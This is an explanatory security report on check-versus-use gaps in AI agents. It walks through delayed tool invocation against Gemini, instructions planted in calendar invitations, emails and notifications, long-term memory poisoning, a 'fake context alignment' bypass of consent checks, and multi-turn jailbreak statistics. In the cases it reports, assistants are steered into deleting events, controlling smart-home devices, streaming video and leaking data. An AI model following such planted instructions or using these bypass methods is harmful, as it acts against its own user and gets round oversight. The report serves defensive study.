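# Time-of-check to time-of-use gaps in AI agents: multi-turn prompt injection, encoded payloads and sandbox escape

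## What a time-of-check to time-of-use gap is

A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap is a security flaw in which a system checks one thing and then acts on another. For example, a program confirms that a user may edit a file, but by the time it writes to the file, the file name points to a different file. Researchers described the flaw in operating systems in the 1970s. AI agents have it too, because they read a page, file or message and take time to work out what to do before acting.

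The check is the moment when a filter, a person or an agent decides that something is safe or true, and the use is the moment when the system acts on that decision. The window is the time between them. A binding is what a name, a screen position or some other reference points to at a given moment. In the classic version of the flaw, a binding changes during the window.

### Agents and the software around them

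An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or email. The model only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, runs the tool calls and enforces permissions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on this layer and notes that many deployments let the model read files, run shell commands and call outside tools with little or no human confirmation of each action.

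A turn is one user message and the agent's response to it, which may involve many tool calls. A session is the whole sequence of turns. Text from early turns normally stays in the model's context (all the input available to the model when it produces its next output), so a sentence can take effect long after it arrived.

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that the model treats as an instruction. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains a line addressed to the model. The model receives both the request and the page as text, and nothing in that text reliably shows who wrote it.

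A filter, or guardrail, is a rule or classifier that allows or blocks text or actions. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach. Rashidi distinguishes prompt injection, which concerns what a model decides, from execution security, which concerns what happens once the decision reaches the operating system. An attacker who has taken over the model's decisions gains nothing if the harness refuses the action, and a well-behaved model can still do damage if nothing constrains it. TOCTOU gaps occur in both areas.

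### The file race

The textbook case comes from Unix, where a few programs run with the authority of the all-powerful "root" account no matter who starts them. Suppose that such a program saves a log to a file of the user's choosing. It should write only where the user could have written without help, so the programmer adds a check. The attack then goes like this:

1. The user names a file in a shared temporary directory, a file that the user is entitled to change.
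2. The program asks the operating system whether this user may write to the file of that name. The answer is yes, and it is correct.
3. Before the program takes its next step, the user deletes the file and puts a link to the system's password file in its place, under the same name.
4. The program opens the file of that name for writing. The operating system receives a request from root and allows it.
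5. The program writes to the password file, which the user never had permission to touch.

Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, studied flaws of this type, in which the object a name refers to changes between one reference and the next. Several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw in their session logging. Bishop and Dilger trace the wider class to two research projects of the 1970s, Protection Analysis and Research Into Secure Operating Systems.

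The race is possible because Unix lets programs refer to a file by path name as well as by file descriptor. The system resolves a path name again each time a program uses it, directory by directory, so another process can change which file the name refers to between the check and the use. A file descriptor is a handle that the system issues when a program opens a file. It refers directly to that file, and another process cannot redirect it. A program therefore avoids the race if it uses the same descriptor for both the check and the use.

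An attacker can exploit the flaw only if two conditions hold. The first, which Bishop and Dilger call the programming condition, is that the code contains an interval in which a later step relies on what an earlier step established. The second, the environmental condition, is that an attacker can invalidate that assumption during the interval. If the file is in a directory that only trusted users can alter, the code still has the flaw, but an attacker cannot exploit it.

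They also give the environmental condition a precise form. Let w(I, o) be true if some untrusted user can alter the binding of object o during the interval I. Then for a file f reached through directories d₁ to dₙ,

w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f)

where ∨ means "or". One weak directory anywhere along the path is enough. If the program reads the file, there is a further worry, because an attacker who can change the contents has no need to redirect the name.

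Finding such flaws was laborious. Bishop and Dilger ran a prototype scanner over version 8.6.10 of sendmail, a mail program with a long record of break-ins. The scanner flagged 24 suspicious intervals, and manual analysis narrowed these to five. One of them let an attacker loosen the permissions on other people's files. Version 8.7 fixed that flaw on systems that can change permissions through a descriptor. Bishop and Dilger also show that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no scanner or other procedure can give a correct answer for every possible program.

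*CWE-367* is the TOCTOU entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It describes a product that checks the state of a resource before using it, where the state can change in between and invalidate the result. The entry's most basic advice is to leave out the check. MITRE concedes that this doesn't fix the underlying problem, but it removes a false sense of security. Better options include locking the resource before the check, or having the privileged program take on the user's identity before it opens the file. With the second option, the operating system applies the user's permissions as it opens the file, so check and use become one step.

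### The formal condition

A definition that fits agents as well as file systems comes from Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, who found the flaw to be widespread among ten open-source browser agents. Write s for the state of the environment. The agent never has s itself, only an observation of it such as a screenshot or a text version of the page. It captures that observation at time t_c, the check, and picks an action a. The harness carries out a at time t_u, the use. Call the states at those two moments s_c and s_u; the window is the interval from t_c up to t_u. Finally, let Bind(a, s) be the concrete element or value that action a refers to when the environment is in state s. A TOCTOU vulnerability occurs when

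s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

In words: the environment changed, and because of the change the same action now lands on a different target.

The file race fits this definition. The action a is "open the file of this name and write to it". In s_c, the name refers to the user's own file, so Bind(a, s_c) is that file. In s_u, the name refers to a link to the password file, so Bind(a, s_u) is the password file. The program issues exactly the same instruction in both cases.

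The second half of the condition implies the first, because if the same action has different targets in s_c and s_u, then s_c and s_u must be different states. Stating both is still useful because it shows how much change is harmless. Processes on a busy machine create and delete many files during the window, but these changes matter only if they change the target of the pending action.

What counts as a "value" in the definition of Bind determines which changes the condition covers. For example, an agent may decide to confirm a purchase because the price is below the user's limit, but the price may rise before the click. The button hasn't changed, so the condition covers this case only if the price counts as part of what the action refers to. Bishop and Dilger faced the same choice with files, and allowed for changes both in the link between name and object and in the object itself. The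 formula doesn't require an attacker, so a late-loading advertisement can satisfy it by accident. The environmental condition separately covers whether somebody can cause the change on purpose.

The largest practical difference between files and agents is the length of the window. In a file race, an attacker has the time between two consecutive system calls, typically milliseconds. An agent has to run a language model between observing and acting, and Jiang and colleagues put that delay at seconds and sometimes longer. When the check is a person's approval, or a filter's scan of a message from an earlier turn, the window can last as long as the session or longer.

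### Complete mediation and remembered checks

Twenty years before the sendmail study, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of them, complete mediation, is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They concluded that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They also concluded that designers should be sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an authority check, because the system must update every remembered result whenever authority changes.

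The file race shows how a program can contain a check and still violate the principle. When the program opens the file, the operating system checks only root's authority, and root may open anything. The program checked the user's authority earlier, and it now relies on that result for a file it never checked. A remembered result can become outdated in two ways. The user may lose the permission, which is the case Saltzer and Schroeder warn about, or the permission may stay the same while the name comes to refer to a different object.

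Asking the user about every command is slow and tiresome, so agent harnesses offer to store the answer. A review of 290 public misuse reports from 13 agent frameworks, cited by Rashidi, found that users routinely had to choose between unrestricted file access and workflows that stopped for constant approval. People who face that choice will tend to approve once and move on. A foolproof way to identify the source of a request is also harder to build than it was on a 1970s time-sharing machine, because the model receives its user's instructions and a stranger's web page in the same form. This is also what makes indirect prompt injection possible.

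Sometimes mediation fails more simply, because the use comes before the check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users at start-up whether they trust the project they have opened. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user accepted that dialog (CVE-2025-59536, since patched). Rashidi considers this a TOCTOU-style race. The fit is loose, because the action did not wait for the check and nothing changed after it, but the case is a clear breach of complete mediation.

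Even this principle has limits. The paper that proposed it presents its eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules. It also raises a question that repeated checking does not answer, which is what should happen when an owner withdraws access from someone who is using a file. Letting the person finish may be unacceptable if the file is sensitive, but cutting them off at once may cause severe disruption. The same dilemma arises when a user revokes an agent's permission halfway through a long task.

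### Checking before decoding

A check can also fail when nothing changes between the check and the use. Many inputs can be written in several ways that mean the same thing to the program that finally uses them. The canonical form is the single plain form to which a system reduces them all before comparing them. MITRE's *CWE-180* describes the mistake of validating input before reducing it to that form. In its example, a program accepts a file path only if it begins with the name of a permitted directory. A path can begin that way and then go back up to the parent directory, so it passes the check but leads outside the permitted area. The fix is to work out the canonical path before checking it.

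Encodings produce the same problem in a form that matters a good deal for agents. An encoding rewrites data in other symbols in a way that can be reversed. Base64 is one of the most common, and *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) gives the internet standard for it. Base64 lets any data travel through systems that can handle only plain text characters. The encoder takes three bytes (24 bits) at a time, splits them into four groups of six bits, and replaces each group with one character from an alphabet of 64 (capital letters, small letters, the ten digits, the plus sign and the slash).

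Base64 encodes the word "hello" as "aGVsbG8=". The letters h, e and l have the byte values 104, 101 and 108. In binary, split into groups of six bits, these three bytes give the numbers 26, 6, 21 and 44, which stand for a, G, V and s. The remaining letters, l and o, have only 16 bits, so the encoder adds two zero bits to reach 18. This gives 27, 6 and 60, which stand for b, G and 8, and the encoder fills the empty fourth place with an equals sign.

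Base64 encoding uses no key, so anyone can turn "aGVsbG8=" back into "hello". Josefsson warns that the encoding hides things such as passwords from view but gives no real confidentiality. Still, a filter that searches for "hello" will not find it in "aGVsbG8=", and the program behind the filter recovers the word when it decodes the string.

Adding the encoded spelling to the filter's list does not help much either. The character 8 in that string carries two spare bits that the encoder added. The standard requires encoders to set these bits to zero but lets decoders ignore them, and a decoder that ignores them will also read "aGVsbG9=" as "hello". Josefsson notes that such spare bits can defeat string comparisons. MITRE recommends decoding input and reducing it to its canonical form before validating it, then making sure that the program does not decode it again, since a second decoding can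 bring back dangerous input after the check.

### Three ways for the check to miss

The thing checked and the thing used can differ because the state changed, because something decoded the data, or because the surrounding context changed.

In the file race, someone or something changes the state between the check and the use, so the attack's success depends on timing. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), which describes itself as the first study of TOCTOU in agents built on language models, defines the flaw as a change to external state, such as a file or an online service's response, after an agent validates it and before the agent uses it. A defender can bind a reference to its target early, as a file descriptor does, or check immediately before use.

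In a decoding attack, the bytes are the same at the check and at the use (s_c = s_u), but the filter and the program behind it interpret them differently. One could write this as something like Bind_check(a, s) ≠ Bind_use(a, s). The attack does not depend on timing or on a second party acting while it runs, so shortening the interval between check and use does not prevent it. The filter has to examine what the program will eventually act on.

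When the context changes, an item's content and spelling stay the same, but its meaning shifts. The reply "yes, go ahead" is harmless after a question about saving a draft but a serious instruction after one about deleting a mailbox. A filter that checks only the reply receives the same words both times. Similarly, text in a file may do nothing inside a sandbox but act as settings for a program outside it. This counts as a change of state if s includes the whole conversation or the whole machine, and the condition from Jiang and colleagues then applies as written. It does not count as one if s is only the file or the message.

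Only the change of state is TOCTOU in the strict sense of CWE-367, which describes a resource that changes between check and use. MITRE classes the decoding mistake as validation that comes too early, and a shift of context matches the wording of neither entry. The following sections include agent cases from all three groups, and this report uses TOCTOU for all of them. This is broader than the strict definition, but narrow labels have separated related work in this field. Rashidi could assign only two of the 39 papers to TOCTOU and put another four under threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which agents find and call external tools. On Rashidi's reading, both groups study systems that validate something and act on it later, but they lack a shared vocabulary.

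## Instructions planted in one turn and obeyed in a later one: the Gemini case

Gemini, Google's AI assistant, can read a user's email, calendar and documents, and on a phone it can also open apps and control smart-home devices. Between 2023 and 2025, outside researchers repeatedly got it to act on instructions that had arrived in an email, document or invitation in an earlier turn. Only the conversation around the planted text changed between the check and the use, and that was enough to make Gemini follow the text and call a tool.

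### The per-turn safeguard

Embrace the Red's *Google Gemini*, a blog post from early 2024 by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes a safeguard he inferred from Gemini's behaviour. In November 2023 he tested the assistant, then called Bard, with content containing instructions to call its tools. Gemini called four of them in one go, including those for flights and hotels, but not the Workspace tool, which opens the user's email and documents. Rehberger concluded that once untrusted content enters the conversation, Gemini will not call certain sensitive tools in the same turn.

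The safeguard addresses what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that has authority and uses it on behalf of someone who has none. The Unix program in the file race is one example, and an assistant that reads a stranger's email with the user's permissions is another. Rehberger found the approach interesting and noted that other vendors had not yet adopted it. The safeguard stops the simplest attack, in which an email contains an instruction to fetch a private document immediately.

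The restriction lasts for only one turn, however, while the email's text stays in the context for the rest of the session. An attacker can therefore use delayed tool invocation, which attaches a condition to the instruction, such as the user sending another message. The model makes no sensitive call in the first turn. When the user next writes something ordinary, the condition is met and the model calls the tool as if the user had asked for it. No untrusted content arrived in that turn, so the safeguard permits the call.

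The flaw is easy to state in symbols. Let Uᵢ be true if untrusted content arrived in turn i. In turn k, the safeguard permits a sensitive call whenever Uₖ is false. But the model's output in turn k depends on the whole context, so a cautious rule would have to look at

U₁ ∨ U₂ ∨ … ∨ Uₖ

and restrict the tool if any of these is true. This has the same form as Bishop and Dilger's condition for file paths.

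Even the cautious rule only shows that untrusted content is present somewhere. The safeguard checks for untrusted content that arrived in the current turn, but it needs to determine whether untrusted content influenced the current call.

### A harmless example

Suppose an assistant follows the same per-turn rule and treats its calendar tool as sensitive. A user asks it to summarise a neighbourhood newsletter. The newsletter contains an instruction for the assistant to wait for the user's next message and then add a calendar entry for a pancake breakfast.

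In the first turn, the check detects new outside content and blocks the calendar tool. The user gets a normal summary. In the second turn, the user thanks the assistant. The check now detects a message typed by the user and a calendar tool call from the model, but no new outside content, so it allows the call and the breakfast appears in the calendar.

In the third turn, the user asks to add a dentist appointment. The check gets the same result as in the second turn and again allows the request, this time correctly. Nothing it examines distinguishes the two requests. The table compares the per-turn rule with two alternatives.

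| Turn | Where the calendar request comes from | Per-turn rule | Rule covering the whole session | Rule based on influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Newsletter summary | No request yet | Blocks the tool | Requires confirmation | Has no call to judge |
| 2. Thanks | The newsletter | Allows the call | Requires confirmation | Blocks the call |
| 3. Dentist appointment | The user | Allows the call | Requires confirmation | Allows the call |

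The rule covering the whole session stops the breakfast if the user reads the confirmation request and declines. It also requires confirmation for the dentist and for every later calendar request in that session. An assistant that mainly reads email would be under this restriction most of the time. The rule based on influence gets all three turns right, but it depends on provenance tracking, the general remedy for flaws of this kind.

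Provenance is hard to track here because the model rewrites what it reads. If the summary repeats the planted line, the line also appears in the assistant's own answer, where a label attached only to the newsletter would not cover it.

### What the planted instructions could reach

In his first demonstration, Rehberger sent an email to a test account and asked Gemini about it. When he sent his next message, Gemini searched the account's files for a particular document and copied its text into the chat. He considered the impact limited at the time because Google had already closed a route an attacker could have used to move that text out of the chat. But he warned that the impact would be high if another route turned up, or if Gemini gained tools that could write as well as read. Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue. According to Techzine, Google then took no further steps against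 delayed tool invocation itself because nobody knew of a remaining way to get the data out.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, now lists the case as AML.CS0038. The record breaks it into six steps: the researcher writes the prompt, the researcher places it in a long email, the user asks about the email, the instruction is held over to the next interaction, Gemini calls the Workspace tool, and the document's text enters the chat. MITRE files the delay under "defense evasion" because its purpose is to get around the restriction on tool calls. The chain ends with the text in the chat, which fits Rehberger's account of the impact.

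MITRE's catalogue also has a separate entry for the technique, *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions*, which defines it as planting instructions that an AI system will follow in response to a future event, such as a keyword or the next interaction. According to the entry, the technique can bypass controls that apply only during the turn with untrusted data. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes the catalogue, lists no defence against the technique.

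By early 2025 Gemini had many more tools. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested Gemini's web and mobile applications and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. They planted instructions in the titles of calendar invitations and the subject lines of emails, and the attack began when the user asked about upcoming events or recent mail. They ran every experiment on their own accounts.

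In these assistants, an orchestrator model plans the work and passes tasks to specialised agents for the calendar, email, smart-home devices and so on. Two guardrails separated the agents: only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent's context was private. But the orchestrator had to receive each agent's output, and the calendar agent's output included the titles of the user's events, so a planted title could reach the orchestrator without breaking either guardrail. When the user later thanked Gemini, the orchestrator started a different agent and carried out the attacker's instruction.

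Nassi and colleagues describe 14 scenarios in five threat classes:

- **Short-term context poisoning** affects a single session. The assistant read out abusive text or recommended an investment that the attacker had chosen.
- **Long-term memory poisoning** affects later sessions as well.
- **Tool misuse** turns an agent's own tools against the user. Asked to read out the week's events, the calendar agent ended up deleting one.
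- **Automatic agent invocation** reaches a different agent. The researchers opened windows, switched on a boiler and turned on lights.
- **Automatic app invocation** reaches other apps on an Android phone. The researchers started a video call that streamed the user, found the user's approximate location, and sent out the titles of six meetings through the browser.

The evidence for the 14 scenarios is uneven. For long-term memory, Nassi and colleagues rely on an earlier demonstration by Rehberger. They infer the phishing scenario from the investment recommendation and extrapolate the self-spreading worm from a demonstration that leaked email subjects. They tested the remaining scenarios on products in public use.

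They reported the findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement printed in the paper, Google called the scenarios "theoretical" but also said it had fixed the issues. It added user confirmation for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. It then reran the original prompts along with many variations. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) provides independent evidence for part of the fix. SafeBreach, a security company where Yair works, retried plain delayed tool invocation after the changes, and Gemini refused every time.

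### Stored memory as the longest window

In all of these cases the window closes when the session ends, because a new session starts with an empty context. Long-term memory removes that limit. Gemini can save facts about a user and use them in later sessions, so text that gets past the check once can have an effect for as long as it is stored.

Embrace the Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published in February 2025, describes an attack on Gemini Advanced, the paid version that had the memory feature. Rehberger found that the safeguard seemed to cover the memory tool too, and that the same delay defeated it. He uploaded a document and asked for a summary, which ended with a question inviting him to continue. His one-word reply caused Gemini to save several false facts, including that he was 102 years old. When he then asked Gemini his age,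 it gave the false one.

Gemini checks a fact once, when it decides whether to save it. It then uses that fact in session after session, with no sign that it came from a stranger's document. Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory* quotes the news site Ars Technica as saying that such memories "will be present in all future sessions". Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted remembered authority checks, and in this case the remembered decision was wrong from the start. Checking the user's later messages cannot fix it, because those messages are genuine.

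The user has some chance of noticing, because Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory, with a link to the page where users can review and delete what it has stored. Rehberger recommended that Google require explicit confirmation before saving anything. He also wanted confirmation for every sensitive tool call once untrusted data is in the context, which is the session-wide rule from the newsletter example.

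Google rated the flaw as low likelihood and low impact, but said the product team might still decide to fix it. Rehberger promised to update his post if that happened, and the post mentions no fix. However, SafeBreach reports that during the work for *Invitation Is All You Need*, delayed tool invocation worked for all of Gemini's other tools but failed to save memories or schedule recurring actions, as if a stricter check protected those actions. Google may have tightened the memory tool after Rehberger's report, or the researchers' prompts may have worked less well on it.

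### A new check and its bypass

The refusals SafeBreach encountered in 2025 came from a new kind of check. SafeBreach's researcher worked out the probable rule by trial and error. Gemini refused to open a window when the user's "yes" was only a trigger set by an earlier message, but it complied when it had just asked the user whether to open the window. The check therefore seemed to compare Gemini's last output with the user's reply to see whether the reply made sense as permission for the action.

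This improves on asking whether untrusted content arrived in the current turn, because it ties the permission to a particular action. But it treats the written conversation as evidence of what the user agreed to. SafeBreach tested the Gemini voice assistant on Android, where many people listen without looking at the screen. Text planted in a notification from an ordinary messaging app made Gemini ask two questions. One asked for permission to act, in a form that the user would not hear or would not understand. The user answered the other, which was harmless. The check found a request for permission followed by a "yes" and allowed the action.

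The check examined a written question and a reply, but the system then used consent the user had given to something else. SafeBreach calls the technique "fake context alignment". The researcher used it to regain control of smart-home devices and video calls. He also saved a false name to long-term memory and set up a daily task that read out the user's recent messages. The stored memory belongs to the user's account, so text received on a phone could affect the same person's sessions on a computer or smart speaker.

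One part of this work is a TOCTOU gap in the strict sense. Gemini had started to check web addresses against a Google list of unsafe sites before opening them, but it then followed redirects without asking the user. So the address it checked could be harmless while the one it reached started an app on the phone.

SafeBreach reported the findings on 17 August 2025. On 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated the injections and the delayed tool invocation. SafeBreach published its account in June 2026. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, also lists the flaw as patched, but it is an automatically generated summary, so the evidence for the fix is essentially Google's own confirmation.

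The fix also works at a different point from the flaw, since the classifier is meant to recognise malicious text as it comes in, whereas the bypass exploited how Gemini interpreted consent. If the classifier catches the text, nothing is left to trigger later, but if differently worded text gets through, the outcome again depends on the check that compares question and reply. SafeBreach mentions no separate change to that check or to the handling of redirects in its account of Google's response.

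### Does the user's part make the risk low?

In every attack in this series, the user must ask about the email, event or notification, and usually has to send a further message. Rehberger compared his memory attack to social engineering because the attacker has to get the user to continue the conversation. Users can also limit who may add events to their calendars. These points support Google's low rating of the memory flaw, and Nassi and colleagues say that industry often regards such attacks as low risk.

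They answered with a formal risk assessment, adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. It scores the likelihood of an attack as the average of six factors, each from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. For a typical attack in the study, the scores are 3 for equipment (a laptop will do), 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge (the attacker needs the victim's email address), 3 for preparation time and 2 for user interaction. That gives

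(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". The assessment combines this with the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats come out as high to critical. Their own list has 10 of the 14 in that range, which is 71%.

To account for the objection, suppose that user interaction gets the worst possible score, 0, for an attack that needs extensive help from the victim. The average falls to 13/6, or about 2.2, which is one category lower ("likely"). Some critical threats become "very high", but the same ten stay at high or above. The conclusion therefore does not depend on how one rates the user's part, but this is partly because the method averages the scores. Cheap equipment can then make up for an uncooperative victim, even though an attack that needs the victim's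 reply will fail without it.

The stronger reply is that the attack relies on things people do anyway, such as checking their calendar and saying thanks, which is why Nassi and colleagues call it "1/2-click". A voice assistant makes the user more likely to respond, because it opens the microphone after asking a question. Nassi and colleagues also warn that assistants that process incoming messages automatically, for example to summarise notifications, could remove the need for the user to do anything.

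A better argument for a low rating is the lack of known victims. These four pieces of work are demonstrations by researchers, and all six factors in the likelihood score measure how easy an attack would be, not how often anyone attempts one. The assessment is good evidence that the attacks were practical in early 2025, but not that they were common.

The two sides disagree less about the memory flaw than they first appear to. Nassi and colleagues rated disinformation through stored memory as low risk, the only one of the 14 they rated that low. A false nickname does little damage by itself, but the harm depends on what else the assistant can do with its memory. The security company Tenable reported a more serious case in *Gemini Browsing Tool*, an advisory rated "High". After Google had restricted the earlier ways of getting data out, Tenable's researchers found that planted instructions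 could make Gemini send the user's saved information and location to an outside website through its browsing tool. Rehberger had warned about this kind of new route when he described the first flaw as limited.

The risk assessment is weakest in its estimate of how much defences help. Nassi and colleagues proposed protections including isolation between agents and user confirmation for actions that involve outside data, and calculated that these would reduce every threat to medium or below. They assumed that an attacker would then need advanced AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors and months of preparation. SafeBreach found its bypass by trial and error and reported it less than two months after Google's statement of 26 June 2025. Google had deployed a different set of defences, so the bypass does not directly refute the estimate, but it suggests that attackers can sometimes get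 past defences with clever wording instead of expensive equipment.

### Google's current protections

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five layers. Classifiers remove harmful content before the model uses it. Extra instructions around the content remind the model to keep to the user's task. Gemini doesn't display external images and removes suspicious links, both of which can leak data. It asks for confirmation before certain risky actions, such as deleting calendar events, and it notifies users when a defence has stopped something. Google also tells users, in *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, that Gemini may answer from only part of the material, leave out the suspicious part, or not answer at all.

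Of these layers, the classifiers protect most directly against delayed instructions, since text that never enters the context cannot take effect later. Confirmation applies at the moment of use, but if the model writes the question, planted text can influence the wording, as it did on the voice assistant. The user at least sees the action that is about to happen if the harness builds the question from the actual tool call and displays it separately.

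Gavish (2026), a member of Google's generative AI security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection has no one-time fix. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, generates variations of them, and retrains its classifiers on them. It also trains Gemini to ignore instructions that appear inside data. Gavish says this training has lowered the success rate of attacks but gives no figure.

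Alongside these learned defences, a central policy engine applies fixed rules on user confirmation, web addresses and tool chaining, in which one tool's output triggers another. Google uses these rules for urgent fixes because staff can change them faster than they can retrain a model. The rules on tool chaining are the closest successor to the safeguard that Rehberger found in 2023. Gavish does not say how long such a restriction lasts after untrusted content arrives, or whether it carries over into the next turn.

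## Filters that judge a conversation one message at a time

Delayed tool invocation got past Gemini's safeguard because the safeguard checked only what had arrived in the current turn. Many content filters have a similar limit because they score each message separately and block those that score too high. Someone can spread a forbidden request over several messages, none of which scores high enough to be blocked. Researchers mostly study this as a kind of jailbreak, an attempt to get a model to produce material that its safety rules forbid. The attacker in a jailbreak is usually the user, but in the Gemini cases the user was the victim.

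### How a divided request gets through

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn jailbreaks, write the model's reply in turn t as

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

where qₜ is the user's message and Hₜ₋₁ is the history, meaning all earlier messages and replies. A filter that scores messages one at a time computes something like F(qₜ). The history affects the model's reply but not the filter's score, so the filter can't tell a harmless "yes, go ahead" from a dangerous one.

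An expenses office has a similar problem if it requires a manager's signature on claims above £500 but applies the limit to each receipt. Someone can then claim £1,000 without a signature by submitting ten receipts for £100 each. The office can fix this by adding up the receipts. Conversations are harder to check because the harm in a combination of messages is not the sum of the harm in each message.

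### Does this count as TOCTOU?

No message changes after the filter passes it, so this case does not fit the strict definition in CWE-367. Whether it fits Jiang and colleagues' broader condition depends on which message is considered.

In a five-turn conversation, the filter passes the first message on its own, but the model uses that message again in turn 5 with four more exchanges in its context. Both halves of the condition can then hold, because the conversation has changed and the message may now contribute to something different. A decision that was right when the filter made it can become wrong as the conversation continues. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe facing this problem when training a classifier in the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, since two conversations can share a harmless opening and only one of them later turn harmful.

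With the fifth message, however, the history is the same when the filter checks it and when the model uses it moments later. The only difference is that the model takes the history into account and the filter does not, so this case is closer to the decoding mistake than to the file race.

One way to test whether a flaw is a timing problem is to repeat the check just before the use. In a file race, this leaves an attacker much less time to swap the file. Here it achieves nothing, because the same filter will pass the same five messages again unless it is given more input. The name TOCTOU therefore fits only loosely, and "a check on too small a unit" would be more exact. TOCTOU applies in the strict sense when a system checks the whole conversation but stores the result, since an approval of the first ten turns may be out of date after the eleventh.

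### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced Crescendo, a multi-turn jailbreak that later studies use as a standard test, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attack starts with a general question and escalates gradually, building on the model's replies. The researchers reported high success rates against the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Anthropic models of the time, and built a tool that automates the attack.

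Studies from 2025 compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks by their success rate, the share of attacks (or of forbidden requests) that led to a reply the judge counted as harmful. In *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attacker succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with five. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a model protected by "circuit breakers", a defence that had held the success rate of a range of single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8% in earlier work. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time. The researchers ran 20 attacks for each model and objective. Each attack could use up to ten turns and ten backtracks, in which the attacker withdraws a message and tries another. A language model scored the results, but its verdicts did not always match the researchers' definition of success, so they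 repeated five attacks by hand to confirm them.

Human attackers can succeed even more often. *M2S* (2025) cites earlier work in which people succeeded more than 70% of the time over several turns on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, while automated single-turn attacks against strong defences had succeeded less than 10% of the time. The number of turns also seems to matter. In *SafeDialBench* (2025), models' safety scores held steady for three or four turns and then fell sharply.

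In *Proprietary Problems*, a report for the network equipment company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. Between the two tests, the rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5. But all three of Amazon's Nova models did better against multi-turn attacks, and Nova Lite's rate fell by almost 35 percentage points. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate by 45 percentage points, so a single setting can matter as much as the number of turns.

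An earlier study of eight open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, found a more uniform pattern. Cisco says multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn attacks. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reports multi-turn success rates from 25.86% for Google's model to 92.78% for Mistral's.

All these figures depend on a judgement about which replies are harmful. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) avoids this by counting payments. It uses attacks from a public contest with prize money, in which people tried to make a simulated bank's agent send money to forbidden recipients. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of these attacks on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, once as the full sequence of messages and once as the final message alone. A per-message filter would examine only that final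 message in the last turn.

At the three policy levels that allowed some recipients and forbade others, the final message alone led to 10 forbidden payments in 39,324 runs, and the full sequence led to 130 in 37,518. However, 112 of the 130 came from one family of attacks, in which people wrote messages meant to convince the model that a check on the recipient had already succeeded. These attacks worked on seven of the 14 models. Without them, the final message alone led to 9 forbidden payments and the full sequence to 18, a small difference based on few cases. An average for "multi-turn attacks" can therefore mostly reflect one trick that needs several messages.

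### The objection about extra attempts

An attacker with five turns has five chances to get a harmful reply. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem*, argue that this explains much of the advantage. As Corll (2026) reports in *Peak + Accumulation*, they found multi-turn jailbreaks roughly equivalent to repeating a single-turn attack, with success after k attempts following the curve

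S(k) = A − B·e^(−ck)

where A, B and c are constants. Simple probability gives a curve of the same shape. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. That is the curve above with A = B = 1 and c = −ln(1 − p). A value of A below 1 allows for requests that the model never grants.

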